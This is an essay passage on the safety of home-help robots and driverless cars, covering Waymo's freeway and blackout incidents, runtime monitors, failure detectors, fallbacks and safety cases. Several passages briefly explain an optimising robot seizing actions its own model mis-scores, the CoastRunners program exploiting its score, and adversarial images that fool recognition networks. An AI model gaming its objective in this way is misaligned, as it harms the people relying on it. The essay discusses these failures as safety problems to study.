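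But a trial in ten homes would not prepare the fleet for a heatwave in which hundreds of residents collapse on the same afternoon. Koopman recommends full rehearsals for such events. The US aviation regulator requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. An exercise might reveal that an airport has the wrong phone number for a hospital, or that a hospital has no plan for twenty patients arriving together. A robot company could likewise have 1,000 robots call its helpline in the same minute and measure how long they wait.

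### When something looks for the bad cases

The past frequency of a mistake is no guide to its future frequency once somebody is trying to cause it. Suppose a home robot unlocks the front door when it recognizes its owner's face, and its camera system mistakes one image in a trillion for that face. At fifty images a second, this would happen by chance about once in 600 years. But a burglar who works out what such an image looks like can print it and use it the same day, and it may work on every robot of that model.

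Such images are possible. Koopman reproduces examples from research by Szegedy and colleagues, who changed a photograph of a bus very slightly and found that a network no longer recognised it as a bus. Fooling a moving robot with a printed picture is harder than altering a digital file, because the burglar cannot control the angle or the light, but the burglar can keep trying until one attempt works.

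A robot can also find bad cases without an attacker, if it picks whichever action its own model scores highest. Suppose the model scores 999 actions in 1,000 sensibly, but the remaining one is harmful and gets a wildly high score. A robot that chose at random would pick a harmful action once in 1,000 tries. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action will pick a harmful one whenever the actions it compares include one with this error. The chance of that is about 3% if it compares 30 actions and 63% if it compares 1,000. The program that went round in circles in CoastRunners had found a similar error in how its designers kept score.

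Ordinary test results still have some value. If testers let the robot choose its own actions, their count of failures includes any mistakes that its search leads it into. But the count becomes misleading when the search changes. In the example, a manufacturer that gave the robot a faster computer, so that it could compare 1,000 actions instead of 30, would raise the failure rate from 3% to 63% without changing the model.

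Testers can search for bad cases too. Liu and Feng trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, so that it faced far more danger per mile than it would on a road. Passing a good search of this kind is stronger evidence than driving the same number of ordinary miles. But they acknowledge that many existing methods handle only short scenes with a few moving objects. An attacker may also try situations that the testers did not.

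### Who gets hurt

Suppose human drivers in a town injure 100 people a year, 90 in cars and 10 who are children on foot. Driverless cars replace the drivers and injure 40 people in cars and 20 children on foot. Total injuries fall by 40%, but twice as many children on foot get hurt.

Some people would still prefer the driverless cars, since almost any safety improvement changes who gets hurt, and 40 fewer injuries is a large gain. Others would object that the children have no say and get no rides in return. Regulators can check whether a total hides such a change by counting each group's injuries separately. Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have, so the imaginary town does not describe its record. The check is much harder for small groups, such as children getting off school buses, because even a large increase in their risk may produce only one or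 two injuries.

In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated its software late that year. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because, as Claims Journal reports, most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

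A fault may barely change a good overall safety record. Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, but that doesn't justify passing stopped school buses. The company could fix that fault and keep the safety benefit, so a fair comparison includes the same car without the fault as well as the human driver.

### How California barred Waymo from its freeways

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The following spring, they began driving into road works, and Waymo listed the early incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past closure signs on ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted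 freeway driving until it had improved how it kept track of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo gave two causes: the software had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, or had failed to recognise the zone.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. All the driverless cars had the software by 29 June. At the end of July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides were returning.

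The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It went briefly onto the shoulder, and Potter describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Waymo updated its software that day to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Within days, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

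On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits for both its public service and its driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and told KQED that these had continued after the restrictions and corrections made in response to the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the department has no authority. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix.

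Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents, and no car hit anything. Waymo could also cite 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A reader might therefore think the department ignored good evidence in favour of alarming video clips.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 82% does not cover freeways. Eleven incidents without an injury are too few to be reassuring, because even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a 24% chance of injuring someone each time a car drives into a closed lane. They probably were not independent, since three cars entered the same closure on 5 November. The people at risk were mostly road workers, and injuries to them would barely affect an average taken over millions of ordinary trips.

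The ban was also narrow. Waymo's cars could keep driving on city streets, where the evidence of their benefits is strong, and the company could still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The department could therefore restrict some of Waymo's driving without losing all of its benefits.

The ban may still do some harm, because some passengers will take freeway trips with human drivers instead, who may be more dangerous overall. The published comparison cannot settle whether they are. It is also unclear how much the summer's repair helped, because the recall reports count incidents without giving the number of freeway miles. The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents, but not by enough. But Waymo had tried to correct the problem in the spring, in the summer and on 6 November, and its cars were still driving into places where people were working, so the ban seems reasonable.

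### The cost of waiting for a better robot

People are good only in most cases too. Carers drop their clients, surgeons make mistakes and drivers fall asleep, yet we let them work without asking for proof that they never will. If a robot does the same job with fewer injuries, refusing it means more people get hurt.

Refusing to allow robots that are good only in most cases can do great harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Rosekind, a speaker at a 2016 symposium, who pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, tried to answer that question by modelling future road deaths. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were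 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, allowing the cars early could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, allowing them early saved more lives under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves explored.

No rival standard offers certainty either. A proof holds only if its assumptions about the world are true, and a robot whose decisions have been verified can still act on false beliefs. Anyone who rejects "good in most cases" because it allows for disaster would have to reject those standards for the same reason.

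This is a strong defence when the possible harms are known and limited in size. If the worst a home robot can do is drop a cup, its makers can weigh the broken cups against the convenience. Ordinary traffic injuries are far more serious, but they are familiar and happen often enough for researchers to measure. They also mostly happen a few at a time, so a regulator that notices an increase can step in before many more people get hurt. For harms like these, it would be a mistake to keep a clearly safer machine off the roads because someone might think of a new way for it to fail.

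The defence is weaker if one failure can affect a whole fleet. Human carers sometimes give the wrong dose of a medicine, but they make their mistakes separately, and somebody usually has time to learn from the first few. Suppose a million home robots install an update that makes them misread a label, and all of them give a double dose that night. If this seriously harms one resident in a hundred, 10,000 people are hurt before anyone can withdraw the update. Human carers might harm as many people, but over several years.

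A disaster could also undermine the argument about delay. Suppose driverless cars do a fifth of American driving, and human drivers would otherwise cause 35,200 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save about 700 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save about 6,300. If an early disaster turned the public against driverless cars and delayed the better ones by a year, the delay would cancel out nine years of the early gains. Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is, but the benefits of an early release have to outweigh that risk as well.

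Whether people can reverse the decision to use robots matters more than whether the harm is irreversible, because deaths that a robot could have prevented are just as irreversible as deaths it causes. A town that tries 100 home robots can send them back, but if it replaces all its carers with robots and the carers move to other jobs, it cannot quickly return to the old arrangement when the robots fail. The town would need stronger evidence before replacing its carers than before running the trial, even if the robots were equally reliable in both cases.

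An elderly resident who lives alone may have nobody to help them except the home-help robot. If the resident collapses in the kitchen, the robot calls an ambulance that would otherwise not have come until a relative visited. Over many homes, this benefit could easily outweigh the injuries the robot causes by pushing on bedroom doors. That is a good reason to prefer the robot to no robot, but it doesn't justify leaving out a rule to call out first and alert someone if nobody answers, which the manufacturer could add at very little cost.

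## Recognising an unforeseen situation and falling back

A home-help robot that alerts someone when nobody answers its call doesn't need to know what has happened behind the bedroom door. It only has to notice that something is unusual and pass the problem to a person. Many engineers would like to protect robots in general this way. On this view, a robot need not handle every situation well, as long as it can tell when it is out of its depth and then do something safe. This works only if three things are true:

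1. The robot recognises that it is out of its depth, in time to act.
2. It has a safe fallback, meaning a simpler behaviour that does little harm in the situation it is actually in.
3. Any help that the fallback relies on is available.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe recognised the danger too late, and the operator who was supposed to intervene wasn't watching the road.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

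A common way to build in a fallback is the simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller operates the robot while a safe controller, simple enough to verify, stands by. A runtime monitor checks conditions while the robot is operating and determines which controller is in charge. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in engineering work, credits the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

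*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that installing two copies of the complex controller instead would not protect against design faults, which are common in learned components. If a network fails to recognise a person on crutches, a second copy will fail too.

In the earlier corridor example, the home-help robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs 0.45 metres to stop on a dry floor. Suppose its monitor runs ten times a second. One cycle might go like this:

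1. The sensors report that the nearest person is standing 0.6 metres ahead.
2. The complex controller, a trained network, proposes carrying on at the same speed.
3. The monitor checks the assumptions it can measure, for instance that two distance sensors agree.
4. The monitor predicts where the robot will be at the end of the cycle. It will have moved 0.1 metres, leaving a gap of 0.5 metres. The safe controller could still stop in that distance, so the monitor lets the command through.

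In the next cycle the network outputs the same command, which would now shrink the gap to 0.4 metres. That is too short, so the monitor rejects the command, the safe controller brakes, and the robot stops five centimetres from the person.

The monitor checks only whether the safe controller could still bring the robot to safety if it took over a tenth of a second later, not whether the network's plan is good.

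The safe controller can rescue the robot only from some states, and engineers have to prove which ones. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the size of this proven region limits the complex controller's freedom. On a wet floor, where the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, the monitor would have to brake for anyone within 1.3 metres, and the robot would hardly get down a busy corridor. Their design, for mobile robots, has several safe controllers and works out during operation which states the robot can recover from in the current conditions. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when the complex controller had learned by imitation.

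A monitor can also check whether φ, the set of assumptions behind a proof, still holds. Manganaris and colleagues describe a formal language called signal temporal logic, which can measure by how much a condition is satisfied or violated. The corridor proof assumes that the brakes can slow the robot by at least 1.67 metres per second squared. If gentle braking tests during an evening show that the floor allows 2.0, then 1.8, then 1.7, the assumption holds each time, but the margin shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03. The monitor can slow the robot before the margin reaches zero.

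This works only for things the robot can measure. The proof about opening doors assumes that nobody is within reach of the door's swing, and no sensor in the corridor measures that. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex architecture because design-stage evidence cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. But the proposed monitor's thresholds come from earlier tests and its safety constraints from earlier proofs, so it can miss situations that the designers overlooked.

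### How well robots detect their own failures

Some detectors compare what a robot senses with its training data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Others look for signs that the task is going wrong. Ahmed and colleagues built a detector from named features inside a robot's network. In simulation, on the policy π0.5, it missed 1% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. It typically raised the alarm ten steps after an attempt began to go wrong. A detector that used the network's raw activity missed 5% of failures and took 25 steps.

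Their results on a real robot arm were weaker. When the arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version they had chosen in advance missed 3 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. With so few failures, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the recordings, which were short because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

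Even the simulated false-alarm rate would cause trouble in a home. Suppose a robot does 50 tasks a day and fails at one in 100. In 1,000 tasks, the detector would catch about ten failures and raise about 30 false alarms. Each home would get about three false alarms every two days. If each one led to a call for help, a million robots would make about 1.5 million unnecessary calls a day.

Different failures also produce different signs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move rapidly and jerkily. The other tends to work better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or makes a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector of erratic behaviour with a vision-language model that judges whether the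 robot is making progress. The paper warns that these two detectors may not cover every kind of failure, and that combining detectors can increase false alarms. Two detectors that each raise a false alarm in 3% of attempts could together do so in up to 6%.

### Why a detector tuned on known surprises may miss others

Suppose testers show a detector thousands of ordinary scenes, and thousands more that contain balloons, fallen chairs or a neighbour's dog. They adjust it until it raises an alarm in 3% of the ordinary scenes and 99% of the strange ones. The 3% figure should be fairly reliable, because the testers can record as many ordinary scenes as they like. But they measured the 99% only on balloons, chairs and dogs. Nobody can take a random sample of situations that nobody has thought of, so the detection rate for those could be far lower.

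The testers can make the test harder by leaving every dog out of the data they use to tune the detector, then checking whether it detects one. A detector that fails has probably just memorised its examples. But a detector that passes may still miss a surprise that nobody thought of, because the testers chose the dog in advance.

In another task, Ahmed and colleagues' real robot arm had to stack two cups inside a third. The detector caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. The attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state that the detector had learned about.

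A detector that uses only the camera finds nothing unusual at the bedroom door, because the door looks the same as on any other evening. It might also raise an alarm every day over a harmless new rug. The useful clues are the silence and the door's stiffness, which the robot has to compare with what usually happens there.

Marron and colleagues use the term "reflection" for this kind of comparison. They think a robot should examine its state and history and notice when an action hasn't had the expected result, unlike a fly that keeps trying to escape through a window pane. The home-help robot would only need to notice that a door that has always opened easily is now hard to move.

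They also recommend probing, in which the robot investigates something it doesn't understand. In their example, a factory vehicle whose route is blocked by a large unknown object looks for similar images online and perhaps prods the object gently, to find out whether it is just an empty cardboard box. They note that designers may have to fit extra sensors for this. The home-help robot shouldn't prod, because pressure on the door would hurt the resident, but it could knock, call out and listen.

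They also suggest letting robots record an object's properties without having to assign it to a known class. A robot that can record only known classes may misclassify an unfamiliar object or fail to record it at all. If it could record properties, a robot that knew nothing about snakes could still register that something was crawling and treat it as dangerous. Likewise, the home-help robot might register something heavy and soft behind the door without having a class for fallen residents.

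### When stopping is not safe

For a robot vacuum cleaner, stopping is nearly always a good fallback, because the worst likely result is that the floor stays dirty or someone trips over the machine. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A car that can't interpret its situation on a railway crossing should get off the tracks first. If the home-help robot stops in the corridor, a resident who has fallen may lie on the floor until morning.

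The safety of a fallback depends on the situation, which is a problem for a robot that has just concluded it doesn't understand the situation. But it may not need to understand much. A car on a railway crossing, for example, has to know that it is on the tracks and which way is clear, but it doesn't have to know what confused it.

Marron and colleagues would let designers decide what a general rule, such as slowing down when confused, means for each machine. "Slow down" may mean reducing speed on a highway but stopping at once in a factory. They would also give robots responsibilities that outlast the task. A driverless taxi that couldn't finish a trip would have to take its passenger to a station or call another taxi, as a friend would.

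The car industry calls a safe fallback state a "minimal risk condition". Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that several companies often design their cars to reach one, typically by pulling over, if the cars can't contact their remote helpers in time. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith argues that the term needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks a car should arguably get a lower official rating for autonomy if, while awaiting help, it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. Such a pause can be dangerous, as in the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, where an SUV driving around a stopped Waymo hit a pickup truck.

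For the home-help robot, a better fallback than stopping would be to release the pressure on the door, stay where it is, and then call out and alert a person, as in the rule suggested earlier. Like that rule, this covers problems no designer has imagined, but it works only if somebody responds.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction until it gets an answer. The agent advises the car but doesn't drive it.

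Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company detected dark traffic signals as early as noon, but says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

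A queue can build this suddenly even if demand rises only slightly. Suppose remote agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 110, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait three minutes. Waymo hasn't said how many requests its agents could handle that evening. A few months later, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

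Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted two minutes or more. It says that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them, and that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo's cars manually at least 63 times.

The city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo in the way and had to move it. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo completely blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a fire. Stalled cars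 also held up buses and trams, one for 41 minutes.

While the cars waited for Waymo's agents, city emergency dispatchers were also waiting for the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service didn't quickly clear the streets, since incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

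### How foreseeable the blackout was

Waymo called the combination of circumstances "a novel challenge". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first put its cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages. On Waymo's account, this sensible precaution failed because the outage was unusually large and the fleet had grown.

In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, said the outage was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Smith suspected that the industry had poor systems for managing queues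 of requests. He also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so helpers might have to free them in a particular order.

The critics have the better case. Waymo could have worked out that a large enough power cut would overload its agents, even though nobody could have predicted which substation would burn. It knew that signals fail during power cuts, that its cars might ask for help at dark signals, and that all of them relied on the same pool of agents. It also had a warning about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers made five calls during an earlier emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

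Waymo blames a backlog of requests, though some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. A lost connection is still a serious possibility in other disasters, and extra agents would be useless to a car that couldn't reach them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. He and Cummings want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

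### What Waymo changed

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a company manager as saying "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city. By then the company had added an alert to warn staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout and notify its cars. Cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to a Waymo director quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

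This change is sensible because it reduces requests when agents are busiest, but it also removes a human check. If a car mistakes a working signal for a dark one, the car may no longer refer it to an agent, so the change is safe only if the cars reliably recognise dark signals without help. Waymo says they do so confidently in most contexts. The human check was itself imperfect. Markey's office cites a finding by federal accident investigators that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, even though the company says its software can reject agents' suggestions.

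The change also applied only to dark signals, and the next unforeseen situations were different. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*). Later that month, the mayor asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). On 18 November, several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

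Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, pausing all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. because more storms were coming (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Withdrawing the whole fleet is also a fallback, and here it did not depend on a car getting stuck first. It works less well for events that aren't forecast, such as a substation fire. It would also be a poor fallback for home-help robots, since residents are most likely to need them during a heatwave or a power cut.

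### Testing the three claims separately

If the home-help robot had no fallback, its makers would have to show that it acts well in every situation it might meet. A fallback lets them make three narrower claims, each of which they can test: that the robot recognises when it can't handle a situation, that what it does next is safe, and that somebody answers when it calls for help.

The easiest thing to test is whether somebody answers when a robot calls for help. The makers can rehearse a mass emergency, with many robots calling the helpline at once, and repeat it in a test building with the mobile network cut. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency wants regulators to require something similar of driverless car companies, which would write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with city agencies, on the road if the agencies asked.

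The fallback is simple enough to examine closely. Engineers can prove that releasing the pressure on a door never increases the force on whatever is behind it, and they can test the routine by staging falls with a weighted dummy. The assumptions behind these checks may still be false in a particular home, but a short routine relies on fewer assumptions than the robot's whole policy.

Recognition is the hardest part to verify, because the makers can measure it only for surprises they have thought of. They can estimate reasonably well how often the fallback is safe and how often help arrives, but they can only guess how often the robot notices a situation it can't handle. If it notices 90% of them, its fallback is safe in 95% of those, and help arrives in 98% of the cases where the fallback is safe, the arrangement works in about 84% of such situations. Perfect recognition would raise that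 to 93%, while guaranteed help would raise it to less than 86%.

They can reduce their dependence on that guess by adding a fallback, such as a timer, that doesn't require the robot to recognise anything strange. Ahmed and colleagues compared their detector with a rule that raised an alarm whenever an attempt outlasted 95% of successful ones. The rule took 49 to 158 steps to raise an alarm after a failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the detector. But a delay of a few minutes matters less to a resident who might otherwise lie on the floor all night. If the robot has to call someone whenever a glass of water hasn't reached the resident within five minutes, it will call on the night of the fall, even if it detects nothing unusual about the door.

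## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Even if the home-help robot has a weak motor, calls out before opening doors and alerts someone when a drink arrives late, it will hurt a resident now and then. Engineers use the term residual risk for the risk left after all the safety measures. They cannot reduce it to zero, so before the robot goes on sale, somebody has to decide whether the risk is small enough.

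### A safety case for the home-help robot

Manufacturers of dangerous machines often support this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. A safety case contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. "The robot is adequately safe" is too vague for any test result to support directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until each has its own evidence.

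Suppose the top claim is that the robot will cause serious harm to fewer than one resident in 1,000 each year, counting the times it fails to get help. A short case might divide it like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot deals safely with every hazard on its makers' list. | A proof that it stops in time, measurements of its greatest force, 300 staged falls |
| 2. The list includes nearly all the serious hazards. | Workshops with carers, visits to homes, a trial in 30 homes |
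| 3. If something else goes wrong, the robot still gets help. | Tests of its detector and timer, rehearsals with the helpline |
| 4. The makers find and repair new problems after release. | A reporting system, and a record of how well earlier repairs worked |

The makers also need what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim, which justifies the step from the narrower claims to the wider one. Here, the side claim would be that if all four narrower claims are true, fewer than one resident in 1,000 will be harmed.

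Claim 2 is the weakest in unforeseen situations, because its only evidence is that people looked for more hazards and found none. Claim 3 partly makes up for this. But the makers could test the detector only on surprises they had thought of, so most of the support for claim 3 comes from the timer.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some suggest that the claim is false, such as a fall behind a closed door that is missing from the list. Others only weaken the evidence, such as the makers realising that they had visited every home in the daytime, when the residents were up. The makers could also ask a separate team to try to refute the claim in a counter-case. That team might well think of the fall behind the door, which the makers could then add to the list, but they would still not know what the second team had missed. Bloomfield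 and colleagues call the question of how to turn such doubts into a level of confidence "very much a research topic", and in many cases engineers simply judge whether a doubt still matters.

Engineers have built safety cases for real autonomous machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes one project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS. The project focused on a single fallback, in which a drone that loses its signal retraces its path and lands. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still consider the general problem of assuring autonomous systems unresolved.

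### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's standard ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A robot that pushes a door against a resident may be working as its designers intended, in which case such a standard would not cover it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that such a weakness causes harm only when a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, exposes it. This seems to describe one of their examples, in which a robotaxi following a long bus with a joint in the middle tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it.

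ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. For the home-help robot, the four groups might include:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A closed door, and the resident answers | A wet corridor, until the engineers lower the robot's speed |
| Unknown | A balloon drifting across the hall | A resident lying behind the door |

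Engineers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and the number of unknown ones by searching for them. They continue until they judge that the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

Nobody can count unknown scenarios, so evidence that few remain has to come from the search for them. If long trials and randomly generated simulations turn up hardly anything new, engineers can argue that they have found most of what matters. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, that makes this argument more exact. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has appeared only once. If home trials produce 200 surprises and 40 of them are one of a kind, the next surprise has about a one in five chance of being a new kind.

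This evidence is useful for estimating how often new surprises will occur, but not how much harm they will do. The estimate also holds only if later homes resemble the ones in the trial. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 presumes engineers can make the risk low enough before release. Engineers may be unable to do so if the hazards have a heavy tail.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case but allows considerable uncertainty at release. Manufacturers must therefore choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use to check whether the case still holds. Suppose the home-help robot's case assumes that the robot will encounter a stiff door and a silent room together less than once a year in each home. If the robots report this combination once a month per home, the manufacturer has to revise the case,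 even if nobody has been hurt.

The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks. Koopman and Widen point out that car makers tend to judge hazards one at a time. If a robot has 500 hazards that each injure somebody once in 10,000 years of use, each one may look negligible, but together they injure somebody once in 20 years of use.

UL 4600 largely lets whoever writes the safety case define what "safe" means. A manufacturer could choose a definition that its robot happens to meet.

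### Three standards for release

A regulator could require a robot to injure no more people than human carers do, which the car industry calls a positive risk balance. Or it could require that no identified hazard pose an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptable only if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A constraint is any limit set by the people whom the system affects, so it can include both of the other standards. These three imaginary robots show how the standards differ:

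| Home robot | No worse than carers on average | No unreasonable risk from identified hazards | Meets every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves injuries overall, but has a known fault that traps fingers in folding doors | Yes | No | No |
| Is slightly clumsy at everything and causes 20% more injuries, with no fault anyone can name | No | Yes | No |
| Causes 30% fewer injuries, with no fault anyone can name, but hurts more visiting children than carers did | Yes | Yes | No |

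Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same point with more extreme cases. In one, driverless cars cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone they kill is a child on a school crossing. In another, every car in a city drives like an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find no particular defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads could become much more dangerous.

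Koopman prefers constraints to a single score because a single score lets a gain for one group offset a loss to another. The idea of using constraints comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the term "satisficing" for accepting a design once it is good enough in every respect, instead of maximizing one number. Koopman compares meeting the constraints to needing both air and water, because extra air doesn't help someone who has no water.

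The drawback is that one failed constraint can keep a robot off the market even if it would prevent many injuries, and people also die during the delay. In response, Koopman proposes setting most constraints at the level of a competent human and requiring nothing more of a robot that meets them. This is reasonable, but only if the constraints are compatible. For example, residents might forbid cameras in bedrooms while their families insist that the robot look inside whenever nobody answers, and no robot could satisfy both demands.

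Koopman and Widen also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the usual definition of a safety case, a change that matters more for unforeseen situations. Under the usual definition, the makers of the home-help robot could define its environment as homes where nobody is lying behind a closed door, and their case would be valid. Under the new one, they also have to show that the robot responds acceptably outside the conditions they designed it for, though the definition doesn't supply the evidence they would need.

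### Limited, justified and open to revision

Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully align a robot with human values. They call misalignment acceptable when the remaining risk is limited and justified, and people can still revise their assessment of it. They compare this to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builders do, but the builders can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

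A risk is limited if there are credible limits to the harm the robot can do, though small risks may add up. Besides likelihood and severity, van Lier and colleagues consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. They would tolerate a fairly frequent failure whose effects are easy to repair, but they say a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

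Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Good sales don't show that a robot's risks are fair, because customers may know little about them or have no realistic alternative. For example, a resident's only other option might be no help at all.

The assessment has to stay open to revision because the world changes. Van Lier and colleagues mention children who burned themselves on playground equipment heated by hotter summers.

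### Harms that people cannot reverse or notice in time

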